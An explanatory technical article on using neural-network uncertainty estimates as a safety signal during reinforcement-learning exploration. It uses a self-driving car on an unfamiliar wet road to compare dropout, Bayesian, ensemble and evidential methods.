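# Uncertainty estimates as a safety signal for reinforcement-learning exploration

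## Safe exploration and the kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and coming to favour the ones that score well. Some of the actions an agent tries do harm. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering the experience an agent needs to learn without causing serious damage. One family of methods estimates where the agent's neural network lacks experience and uses the estimate as a warning to slow down, hand over to a human or pick a different action.

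*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learned to steer by trial and error on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The car was a two-seat electric Renault with one camera, an on-board computer and a safety driver. At each step, the software took in the camera image, speed and steering angle, and output a new steering angle and target speed. The rule that maps an agent's observations to actions is its policy. Training tries to maximise the reward, which here was forward speed summed until the safety driver stepped in, so a policy earned more the further it drove unaided.

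Now suppose that all the driving took place on dry days, and the car comes to its first wet bend. A safety violation is an event the designers want to rule out, such as leaving the lane. The safe set contains the states in which no violation has happened. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) measure a controller's safety as the probability that the car stays in this set throughout a fixed period. *Guardian* (2025) applies a similar distinction to actions, using a yes-or-no test $g(s,a)$ for whether action $a$ is permissible in state $s$. A steering angle that passes this test on the dry bend may fail it on the wet one, even at the same speed and with almost the same camera image.

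### Why exploration noise ignores danger

An agent that always took the action it currently rates best would never find a better one. It has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know in order to learn from them. Kendall and colleagues did this by adding a random offset $x_t$ to the policy's output, and updating the offset at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t) + \sigma\epsilon_t$$

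Here $\mu$ is the level to which the offset drifts back, $\theta$ sets how strongly it drifts, and $\sigma$ scales a fresh random kick $\epsilon_t$. The formula has no term for road conditions, so the kick has the same distribution on a dry straight as on a wet bend. The safety driver kept the car on the road. Kendall and colleagues describe tuning the noise to balance its usefulness for learning against the comfort of the driver, who finds small, quickly fading offsets easier to anticipate.

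Other standard exploration methods are no better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses epsilon-greedy exploration, which occasionally picks a random action, and R-max, which treats untried actions as if they would turn out well. Neither has a mechanism for avoiding danger, and R-max would steer the agent toward the puddle. Strategies that follow one exploratory plan over many steps could be worse, since carrying out a bad plan can do more damage than a few random actions.

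Designers can write the dangers in by hand, for instance with a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets close to the ground. This works while the list of possible failures is short and someone has thought of all of them. An uncertainty estimate can signal danger on a wet road even if nobody thought of wet roads, as long as the estimate is high when the road doesn't look like the ones in the training data.

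### Missing data, noise and deliberate randomness

Not every kind of uncertainty works as a safety signal. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used survey, sets out the usual division between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or noise that more data would not reduce. The wet bend is an example of epistemic uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a pedestrian who may turn left or right. However many pedestrians the system has watched, the observed path will sometimes not show which way this one will turn.

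More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if the data are informative about the question. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case that closely fits the car example. All the training data come from condition 0 (dry), where the outcomes are coin flips that carry no information about a hidden fact. In condition 1 (wet), that hidden fact, say whether the tyres grip, determines the outcome. Before any wet driving, there is one bit of uncertainty about the wet outcome, all of it epistemic. It is still one bit after a million dry runs, but a single wet run removes it. In a noisier version where a small share $\eta$ of the data comes from the wet condition, $n$ samples remove almost none of the uncertainty unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$. The construction is deliberately extreme, since real dry driving does reveal something about tyres, but the data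 that would settle the question still come from wet driving, where the car may crash.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have used the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, and have wrongly treated a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy. The terms are still useful for describing where uncertainty comes from, as long as no one mistakes an "epistemic" estimate for a measured error rate.

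In reinforcement learning, actions can also vary because the policy is stochastic, meaning that it assigns a probability to each action and then samples one. This is often by design. The maximum-entropy objective in *Guardian*, for example, rewards a policy both for high return and for spreading its choices. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) counts the policy's randomness as aleatoric, alongside random rewards and transitions. That grouping makes sense for an algorithm that estimates future reward. For a warning signal, it is better to keep deliberate randomness separate, because the designers chose it and can switch it off, and it has no particular connection with danger.

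The spread of a policy's actions is, by itself, a poor guide to its epistemic uncertainty, and it can mislead in both directions. After long practice on an empty dry road, the data may leave no doubt that two lines through a bend are equally good. The best policy under a maximum-entropy objective then chooses each with equal probability, so its actions vary a lot although its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. On the wet bend, the same network may put 99% of its probability on one steering angle, even though it was never trained on wet roads.

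### What a Bayesian driving network adds

Much of the work on driving uses an end-to-end driving network, a single neural network that maps camera images to steering or other controls, without separate modules for finding lanes or planning a route. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The usual network for images is a convolutional network, in which each unit in the early layers takes input from only a small window of the previous layer. This reduces the number of weights and suits the network to detecting local features such as edges.

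Training ordinarily ends with one fixed set of weights, which produces an output even for inputs unlike the training data. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a network that has seen only highways and still returns a steering angle when shown a dirt track. If the network chooses among steering classes, a final softmax function turns its raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, and it can give one class a very high probability even for images far from anything in the training data.

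A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. It starts from a prior, a distribution chosen before training, and Bayes' rule turns this into the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, the distribution over weights $w$ after taking the training data $D$ into account. (Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so practical methods approximate it.) To predict an action $a$ for an observation $o$, the network averages over all the weights that the posterior still leaves open:

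$$p(a \mid o, D) = \int p(a \mid o, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This average is the predictive distribution. It reflects uncertainty better than the output of a single network, but it blends the different sources of variation. For example, when there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, the predictive distribution might put half its probability on swerving left and half on swerving right. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues point out that the average steering angle then points straight at the obstacle, so the ambiguity is worth detecting. But it can have several causes. Perhaps every plausible set of weights gives fifty-fifty because the human drivers in the training data went left half the time. Perhaps every set gives fifty-fifty because the training objective rewarded randomness. Or half the sets may strongly favor left and the other half right, because the training data contained no obstacle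 of this sort.

Missing data, noisy human driving and deliberate randomness all produce the same average. Only missing data makes different sets of weights disagree, and Bayesian methods are meant to capture that disagreement. They can't distinguish noisy human driving from deliberate randomness, because in both cases each set of weights gives the same even split. Telling those two apart requires knowing how the network was made.

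### From an unfamiliar road to a crash

The case for using epistemic uncertainty as a safety signal depends on two inferences, both plausible but neither guaranteed. The first is that the network's action is unreliable when the state is unfamiliar, and the second is that an unreliable action may do harm. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about early training, when an agent inevitably visits states about which it has little data.

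The 2019 driving tests by Michelmore and colleagues offer some evidence on whether unfamiliar conditions make a network unreliable. The tests involved no exploration, because the networks were fixed after learning to imitate driving in a simulator. All the training data had the weather setting "clear noon", and the networks were tested on taking a roundabout exit in that weather and others. One network, which approximated the posterior using dropout (randomly switching units off), was perfectly safe in its training conditions. Its probability of staying in the safe set was 0.87 over the weathers without rain and 0.58 when rain was included. Another network, which used a different approximation, had a probability of 0.91 across all the weathers, although rain was equally new to it. Unfamiliarity made trouble more likely for the first network and apparently had little effect on the second,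 but the tests covered only one roundabout, and the probabilities have an error margin of 0.05 either way.

Whether an unreliable prediction causes harm depends on conditions outside the network. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with small vehicles, real and simulated, that learned by colliding with things. Its starting point is that a fast collision might damage the robot but a slow one is unlikely to, so a bad steering command can do no damage at walking pace.

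Harm can also arrive without any unfamiliarity at all, which the chain doesn't cover. Crossing familiarity with danger gives four cases.

| Case | Example | Epistemic uncertainty | Effect of braking whenever uncertainty is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | The dry training road, empty | Low | None, rightly |
| Familiar and dangerous | A much-driven crossing where pedestrians sometimes step out | Low | None, and the danger goes unnoticed |
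| Unfamiliar and safe | Fresh road markings, at walking pace | High | A needless stop, and a lost chance to learn |
| Unfamiliar and dangerous | The first wet bend, at speed | High, if the estimate works | A useful stop, if stopping is itself safe |

Both qualifications in the last row are serious. Lütjens and colleagues note that deep networks tend to be overconfident on data unlike their training data, so the uncertainty estimate may fail in exactly the situations it is needed for. They also point out that stopping or slowing isn't always safe, for example on a highway. Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty won't help with the familiar and dangerous row. The pedestrian example requires a prediction of harm, learned from cases where harm occurred or nearly did.

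How often the useful cases outweigh the others is an empirical question, which can be studied by measuring calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about one in ten of the moments to which it assigns a 10% chance of a crash should end in a crash. Discrimination is how well a score ranks dangerous cases above safe ones. It doesn't depend on the score's scale, so a score can discriminate well and still be useless as a probability. In the 2018 study, again with fixed imitation-trained networks in a simulator, Michelmore and colleagues labelled 200 images by hand as safe or unsafe for the predicted steering angle. Their best score ranked an unsafe image above a safe one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

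### Harm during training and harm by the finished policy

Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_{\text{last}}$. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected cost of a policy, where cost counts safety violations. The common requirement, $J_c(\pi_{\text{last}}) \le \beta$ for some permitted level $\beta$, applies only to the last policy. Mani and colleagues define the main aim of safe exploration as limiting the total expected cost of all the policies, $\sum_i J_c(\pi_i)$, while still learning to do the task well. Their second aim is to avoid policies that have a low expected cost but occasionally cause a catastrophe.

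The car on the private road shows how much safety during training can differ from the safety of the finished policy. When the car learned directly from camera pixels, the finished policy needed one takeover on the 250-metre route. Training it took 35 episodes, each of which ended because the safety driver intervened or the car exceeded 10 km/h, after an average of less than nine metres. A version that first compressed the image needed 11 such episodes and then drove the route with no takeover. Someone who read only the test results would miss these training failures. The safety driver and the low speed limited their consequences, which would have been serious on a public road.

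Newer benchmarks have begun to report constraint violations during training as a separate measure. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated control tasks, measures how far a method exceeds its permitted cost on average over training. P3O, the algorithm with the highest average learning efficiency, also violated the constraint most during training on seven of the eight tasks compared. On a task with a simulated humanoid, its average overshoot was larger than the permitted cost itself. These results suggest that fast learning can make the dangerous period more dangerous even as it shortens it.

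Safety during training is the harder goal. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) observes that guarantees for the intermediate policies typically need extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe starting policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even a single violation may be unacceptable, during training or after it, and that an average will not reveal it. Kahn and colleagues, however, hold that their robots must experience some collisions to learn to avoid them. A sensible target for such robots is to keep collisions gentle, because they would have nothing to learn from if they had none.

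The driving studies with Bayesian networks apply mainly to finished policies, because the weights stayed fixed during the tests. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues warn against judging one controller's uncertainty on a drive steered by another, since each controller's decisions determine which states it reaches later. During exploration, every update changes the controller slightly, so a warning that worked earlier in training may concern roads the car no longer takes.

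## Estimating uncertainty in a policy network

Practical methods average over a sample of plausible weights instead of all of them, or avoid sampling altogether. When the camera shows the first wet bend, most methods run the image through several variants of the policy network and collect the steering angles, for example 4°, 5°, 4°, 11° and 3°. If the variants differ only in ways that more data would resolve, the spread of the angles measures epistemic uncertainty. None of the methods fully meets this condition, and they fall short in different ways.

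### Monte Carlo dropout

During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units at every step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. It usually stops when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on while the car drives. The computer draws a random pattern of units to switch off, runs the image through the rest and records the steering angle, then does the same with a fresh pattern. After $T$ runs, the mean and variance of the angle are

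$$\bar a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(o, W_t), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(o, W_t)^2 - \bar a^2$$

where $f(o, W_t)$ is the angle for image $o$ under the $t$-th pattern. For the five angles above, the mean is 5.4° and the standard deviation about 2.9°.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) showed that training with dropout can count as approximate Bayesian inference, with each dropout pattern a draw from an approximate posterior. This posterior is odd because the weights leaving a unit are either at their trained values or all zero. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) pointed out that this leaves the training objective ill-defined. Training is supposed to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the approximation and the true posterior, but a distribution made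 of isolated spikes has no finite divergence from a smooth one. *Deep Insights*, a theoretical chapter on dropout, describes the usual workaround, which replaces each spike with a very narrow bell curve, and notes that the objective diverges as the curves get narrower.

Dropout needs only one trained network, but each decision takes $T$ runs. The 2019 driving tests by Michelmore and colleagues used a bound under which more than $\ln(2/\gamma)/(2\theta^2)$ draws suffice to estimate a probability to within $\theta$, with confidence $1-\gamma$. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that means 738 runs per image, though a rough idea of the spread takes far fewer. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2023), in *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks*, consider repeated runs too slow for many real-time uses, including autonomous driving. Their alternative makes a single run in which every unit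 carries a mean $E$ and a variance $V$ instead of one number. A dropout layer that switches units off with probability $p$ changes these to

$$E' = (1-p)E, \qquad V' = (1-p)^2 V + p(1-p)V + p(1-p)E^2$$

This is an approximation, because it ignores correlations between units and assumes bell-shaped distributions in some layers. All of dropout's uncertainty starts out as the variance $p(1-p)E^2$, because $V$ is zero before the first dropout layer. That term depends on the dropout rate and the size of the unit's output, and doesn't include the number of training examples.

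### A spread that need not shrink

Take a single weight $w$ that dropout keeps with probability 0.9, dividing it by 0.9 when kept so that the average stays at $w$. Its value is $w/0.9$ nine times in ten and zero otherwise, so

$$\mathrm{Var} = 0.9\left(\frac{w}{0.9}\right)^2 - w^2 = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\,w^2 \approx 0.111\,w^2$$

If the weight contributes 6° of steering, the standard deviation is 2°, after ten examples or ten million.

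For comparison with an exact posterior, suppose the task is to estimate one weight from $N$ readings, each equal to the weight plus noise of variance 1, with a prior that also has variance 1. The formula for linear models in *Deep Insights* then gives a posterior variance of $1/(N+1)$. If the weight is 1, dropout's variance of 0.111 happens to match the posterior variance after eight readings. After 999 readings the correct variance is 0.001, but dropout still gives 0.111.

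A larger network can reduce the spread by distributing its computation across more units. If $n$ independent units each contribute $w/n$, the variance falls to $0.111w^2/n$. But gathering more data doesn't guarantee that the network will distribute its computation this way.

Ian Osband criticised dropout on these grounds in 2016, in a paper whose title mentions "the dangers of dropout". In 2018 Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer stated the objection as a short lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training at a fixed dropout rate minimises an average loss. Copying every example a thousand times does not change that average, so the best weights and the dropout distribution stay the same. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but it matters in practice for exploration, because a car that has taken the wet bend a thousand times may get much the same warning as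 one that has taken it once, and keep braking there unnecessarily.

The reply is to learn the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, who thank Osband for discussions that led to the work, minimise

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i \in S} \log p(y_i \mid f(x_i)) + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

with respect to the weights and the dropout rate of each layer. The first term measures how badly the network fits a batch $S$ of $M$ examples. The second measures how far the dropout distribution $q$ is from the prior, and it includes a term that pulls the rates toward 0.5. Because the second term is divided by the total number of examples $N$, its pull weakens as data accumulate and the fit drives the rates down.

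One technical obstacle is that a unit is either on or off, and gradient methods can't adjust a yes-or-no choice smoothly. Concrete dropout therefore uses a soft switch:

$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\big[\log p - \log(1-p) + \log u - \log(1-u)\big]\right)$$

The variable $u$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and $z$ is the degree to which the unit is off. At a low temperature $t$, nearly every $z$ is close to 0 or 1, but $z$ still varies smoothly with $p$.

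In tests on a noisy straight line, the rates did fall, from nearly 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Gal and colleagues also tried the method in reinforcement learning, on a simulated cart with a hanging pendulum that the agent had to swing up and balance. The dropout network predicted the cart's next state, and the agent used these predictions to choose its actions. The agent's reward with learned rates matched its reward with a fixed rate of 0.1, while the uncertainty fell from episode to episode.

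Learning the rate answers the lemma but leaves a problem for safety. In both tests, uncertainty fell on inputs like those the network had already trained on. But each layer has a single rate that applies to every image, so a million drives on dry roads would also lower the rate on the wet bend, even though they may hold no information about wet roads, as in Young's coin-flip construction. Learning the rate ensures that uncertainty falls on familiar roads, but a good warning also has to stay high on unfamiliar ones.

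The learned dropout rate isn't always good. *Deep Insights* proves for a linear model that the best rate goes to zero as data grow without limit. But in one of its experiments with a finite dataset, the objective favoured a rate of 0.5, while the network predicted new data better with no dropout. Osband and colleagues accept that concrete dropout improves the approximation in the long run, but note that it has no guarantee of how fast it converges or how close it gets to exact inference.

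### Dropping whole feature maps

Dropout needs adapting for camera images. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the image, producing a grid of outputs called a feature map. Neighbouring units in a map often have almost the same value. If dropout switches off one unit that responds to a lane marking, its neighbours still pass that information to the next layer, so the change has little effect. Spatial dropout switches off entire feature maps instead.

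Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, compared the two on recorded driving. They fitted a Toyota Prius with sensors and collected more than seven hours of data across varied roads and weather. Their network had five convolutional layers, then four fully connected layers, and learned to predict how tightly the human driver was turning. Dropout kept each convolutional feature map with probability 0.9 and each unit in the fully connected layers with probability 0.5. The trained models ran in real time on the car's own computer.

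Training converged faster with spatial dropout. The team also divided each prediction's error by its variance, a ratio that is large when a prediction is both wrong and confident. The average was 1.74 with spatial dropout and 2.67 with ordinary dropout. This favours spatial dropout, but a method can also lower the ratio by overstating its variance, so the result doesn't establish calibration.

Amini and colleagues found higher uncertainty on tight turns, where they had less data, and took this as a sign that the method works. The larger outputs that tight turns require may also explain the result, because dropout's variance grows with the square of a unit's output. The spread could therefore be greater on tight turns even if the training data contained plenty of them. Separating the two explanations would require training on a set in which tight turns are common. The study tested imitation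 of recorded human driving, so it involved no exploration, and it did not count crashes.

### Fitting a distribution over the weights

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own bell curve. Training adjusts the curves' centres and widths to bring their combined distribution as close as possible to the posterior, usually by minimising the KL divergence. To estimate uncertainty about the wet bend, the computer draws each weight from its curve, runs the network on the image, and repeats the process, again using $T$ runs per decision. The network stores about twice as many numbers because each weight needs both a centre and a width.

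"Mean-field" means that the curves are independent of each other, and this assumption can make the spread far too small on unfamiliar images. Suppose a linear steering model uses two features, a painted line and a kerb, that always appeared together in $N = 99$ training images. The images fix the sum of the two weights but say almost nothing about how it divides between them. With noise and prior variances of 1, the exact posterior covariance is

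$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 99 \\ 99 & 100 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}$$

Now the car meets a road with a painted line and no kerb. The exact variance of the prediction is $100/199$, or about 0.50. Independent curves can't represent that one weight is low when the other is high, and the closest fit gives each weight a variance of only $1/100$. The mean-field estimate is therefore about fifty times too small, on the kind of image that should raise a warning. This may matter less in deep networks, as Brach and colleagues cite research suggesting that independent curves approximate the predictive distribution of these networks well enough.

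Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape, where low ground represents weights that are probable given the data. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its path for several steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. Repeating this many times produces a collection of weight sets whose distribution approaches the true posterior. In the 2019 driving tests, Michelmore and colleagues simulated ten steps before each accept-or-reject decision.

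When the policy is running, HMC is no slower than dropout, since each stored set of weights needs one run. Training is the slow part, because every simulated step requires a gradient over the training data. Brach and colleagues describe this family of methods as far too slow for networks of ordinary size. Exploration adds to the problem because new data keep arriving and the old sample of weights goes out of date.

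Even an exact posterior that gives useful warnings can lead to bad driving in new conditions. Suppose the steering model has a feature for reflections on the road surface, and its value is zero in all the dry training images. The data carry no information about that feature's weight, so its posterior is still the prior, with variance 1. On a wet road where the feature has the value 3, the weight adds $3^2 \times 1 = 9$ to the variance of the steering prediction, as it should for a warning. But each sampled network also adds a random multiple of the reflection value to its steering, whereas ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have set the weight to zero. Averaging the samples cancels the random part in a linear model, but it may not in a deep network. Something similar may have happened on the roundabout, where Michelmore and colleagues attributed many of the HMC network's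 departures from the safe set to its wide variance.

### Making only the last layers Bayesian

Most of the computation for a camera image takes place in the convolutional layers. A common shortcut is to train these layers normally, fix their weights, and treat only the last few layers as uncertain. The image then passes through the convolutional layers once, and only the small top part runs repeatedly. This made HMC feasible in the 2019 driving tests. Michelmore and colleagues fixed the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer of PilotNet, a standard driving network, and applied all three approximations to the layers above. The variational and HMC networks used the fixed features from the dropout network.

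Write $\phi(o)$ for the features that the fixed layers compute from image $o$. The predictive distribution becomes

$$p(a \mid o, D) = \int p(a \mid \phi(o), w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

where $w$ now stands for the last layers' weights only. The image enters the formula only through $\phi(o)$. If a wet bend and a dry bend produce the same features, the two predictive distributions are identical, and no amount of sampling from the last layers will tell the roads apart. This can easily happen, because training on dry roads gives the fixed layers no reason to preserve a difference between wet and dry asphalt. The driving tests lost some detail even earlier, as they reduced every picture to 64 by 48 grey pixels.

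Results on learned dropout rates give some support to the shortcut. Gal and colleagues found that the rate in the earliest layers often fell to nearly zero with enough data, which may mean that little uncertainty remained about the basic features. The rate stayed higher on small datasets, and they advise against removing dropout from those layers in advance. A low rate also shows only that the features suit the training images, not that they would suit unfamiliar ones, such as images of a wet road.

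Treating the features as fixed also causes problems during exploration. A policy's convolutional layers usually keep changing while it learns from camera images, and a posterior computed for earlier features doesn't apply to the new ones. An engineer has to recompute the posterior at intervals or freeze the features early, when the agent has seen few kinds of road. If the features must be treated as fixed, a separate check on whether the image looks familiar would partly compensate.

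### Ensembles and random priors

An ensemble is a set of complete networks trained separately. Each starts from different random weights, and in a bootstrapped ensemble each also trains on its own random selection of the data, for instance by including each experience with probability one half. On the wet bend, all $K$ networks receive the same image and produce $K$ steering angles. The method assumes that the networks will agree where the data are sufficient to determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Each decision requires running all $K$ networks, which can be done in parallel. Training computation and memory use also grow with $K$ unless the networks share some layers. If they share the convolutional layers, the ensemble has the same blind spot as a Bayesian last layer.

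Bootstrapping has a more specific weakness, which Osband and colleagues describe for an agent that has never received a reward. Every sample of its data contains only zero rewards, so every member of the ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been. Similarly, if a car has never crashed, all the members of an ensemble trained to predict crashes could agree that the wet bend is safe. They would agree because they lacked examples, but their agreement would look the same as agreement based on evidence.

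The remedy of Osband and colleagues is to add to each member a second network with random weights that never change. Member $k$ estimates the value of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the future reward to expect after taking it, as

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Training adjusts only the first network, $f_k$. The second, $p_k$, keeps its random weights and serves as a random prior function, scaled by $\beta$. Where there are data, $f_k$ learns to cancel the random part, so the members give similar outputs. Their outputs still differ in regions without data, because training has not taught $f_k$ to cancel $p_k$ there.

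In the one-weight problem from earlier this procedure gives the exact answer, provided that each member also adds fresh noise to its data. A member draws a random prior value $\tilde w$ and fits its noisy readings $\tilde y_i$ with a penalty for moving away from $\tilde w$. The result is

$$w = \frac{\tilde w + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde y_i}{N+1}$$

Each of the $N+1$ random terms has variance 1 across members, so the variance of $w$ is $(N+1)/(N+1)^2 = 1/(N+1)$. This is the exact posterior variance, and it shrinks as data is added. The proof covers linear models with Gaussian noise. For deep networks, the only argument for the method is that it is correct in this simple case.

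Ensembles have a further advantage for agents that learn values. Such an agent usually trains its estimate for one state on its estimate for the next. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, and the value $Y$ of state 2 is uncertain. If training fits a distribution for $X$, the value of state 1, by minimising the expected squared difference from an independent draw of $Y$, it minimises

$$(\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

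The minimum is at $\sigma_X = 0$, so all the uncertainty about state 2 has vanished at state 1, where the car still has time to brake. Osband and colleagues note that most earlier variational methods for reinforcement learning used this loss, and that exact inference wouldn't fix the problem. Each member of their ensemble trains on its own estimate of the next state, so disagreement about state 2 carries back to state 1.

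The experiments tested exploration in simulated tasks and measured reward. One task was a grid in which only one sequence of up to 60 moves led to a reward, and each step along it incurred a small penalty. Only the ensemble with random priors learned the larger versions. It was also the only method tested that ever earned a positive reward on a task that required swinging up a pole hanging from a cart. The random priors helped because some member of the ensemble would overestimate the value of an unvisited state, leading the agent to go there. This matters for safety because disagreement among the members can make a car slow down or drive into a puddle, depending on how the algorithm uses it.

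In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) applied the method to a simulated 16-metre truck on a three-lane motorway. They used ten ensemble members with $\beta = 50$ and measured uncertainty as the spread of the members' value estimates relative to their mean. In situations unlike the training traffic, the trained ensemble indicated high uncertainty and chose safe actions, while a standard single-network agent caused collisions. However, the uncertainty check operated only after training. During training, one randomly chosen member drove each episode unchecked, so the study offers no evidence that the ensemble would have made exploration safer.

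Random priors are arbitrary, which is their weak point. If $\beta$ is too small, the ensemble members may agree in unfamiliar states, and if it is too large, the noise makes learning harder. Hoel and colleagues chose their settings by an informal search because a systematic one would have taken too much computation.

### Evidential outputs

Deep evidential regression produces an uncertainty estimate in a single run of a single network. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use it in a safety critic trained on a robot, because repeated runs would delay the robot's control. For each input the network outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the prior scale above), which describe a belief about the target $z$. The target has an unknown mean $\mu$ and an unknown noise variance $\sigma^2$:

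$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(m, \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta)$$

The last two lines together make up a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Here $m$ is the best guess, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the noise, whose expected variance is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha > 1$. The number $\nu$ acts like a count of earlier observations supporting the guess. Given $\sigma^2$, the variance of $\mu$ is $\sigma^2/\nu$. Its mean is $m$ whatever the noise, so the noise adds nothing further, and averaging over $\sigma^2$ gives the epistemic variance:

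$$\mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{\nu} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

If $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, the expected noise variance is 1. The epistemic variance is then 0.25 for $\nu = 4$ and 0.01 for $\nu = 100$.

Integrating out $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student-t distribution for $z$, with centre $m$, squared scale $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$ and $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The main training loss is the negative log-probability of the observed target under this distribution.

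The difficulty is that the curve has three settings and the network has four outputs. Keep $m$ and $\alpha = 3$ fixed, and compare two networks:

| | $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Noise variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Network B | 99 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

Networks A and B give exactly the same Student-t curve, and so the same loss on any data. The data determine the total variance, but the loss is the same however that variance is split between noise and epistemic uncertainty. The estimated epistemic share would be half for network A and one per cent for network B.

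Shithil and Liu add a penalty, $|z - m|(2\nu + \alpha)$, to discourage confident mistakes. This breaks the tie, but unhelpfully, because some error always remains on noisy data and the penalty keeps pushing $\nu$ down however many examples there are. Duplicating the dataset also leaves the average loss unchanged, just as with a fixed dropout rate, so $\nu$ isn't really a count of anything. The penalty applies only to inputs in the training data, so on the wet bend $\nu$ is whatever the network extrapolates.

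$\beta/(\nu(\alpha-1))$ is a learned score that does not meet the definition of epistemic uncertainty, despite its Bayesian name. It can still be useful if it tends to be high in unfamiliar states, and Shithil and Liu report that theirs was better calibrated than dropout and ensemble baselines on robot manipulation. The case for using it must rest entirely on this kind of evidence, because the formula itself gives no reason to expect higher scores in unfamiliar states.

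### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends partly on the time available per decision and partly on whether the policy is still changing. Training time may matter less than expected. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) compared uncertainty methods on a prediction task, and each model took roughly 100 minutes to train regardless of method. The paper also notes that its epistemic estimates leave out how the predictions would change under a different network architecture. This limitation applies to every method here as usually run, since all the variants share one architecture and may make the same mistakes.

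Comparisons on learning policies are more informative than comparisons on fixed datasets, because a policy's actions determine what data it gets. Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017) ran an early benchmark of dropout, a variational method and other Bayesian techniques on dialogue systems, where random exploration gives a real user a randomly chosen reply. For a policy that is still exploring, an ensemble with random priors has the strongest case. Its spread shrinks with data in the cases that can be checked, and it doesn't depend on having already seen a failure. If ten networks are too many for the car's computer, concrete dropout is a compromise that needs less computation, though it needs testing on images that are truly unlike the training data.

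| Method | Runs per decision | Assumption | Known defect | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, fixed rate | $T$, or one with an approximation | Random masks resemble the posterior | Spread need not shrink with data | A quick first test on a finished policy |
| Concrete dropout | As above | One learned rate per layer is enough | Rate falls for unfamiliar images too | Growing datasets with little computing power |
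| Mean-field variational inference | $T$ | Weights are independent | Spread can be far too small on new combinations of features | Networks too large for HMC |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One per stored weight set | The model and prior are right | Very slow to train; samples can drive badly in new conditions | Small networks, or checking other methods |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | $K$ | Members differ where data are missing | Members may all agree where nothing has ever gone wrong | Policies with varied data that include failures |
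| Ensemble with random priors | $K$, each with an added prior network | Random functions stand in for prior doubt | Scale of the priors needs tuning | Policies that are still exploring |
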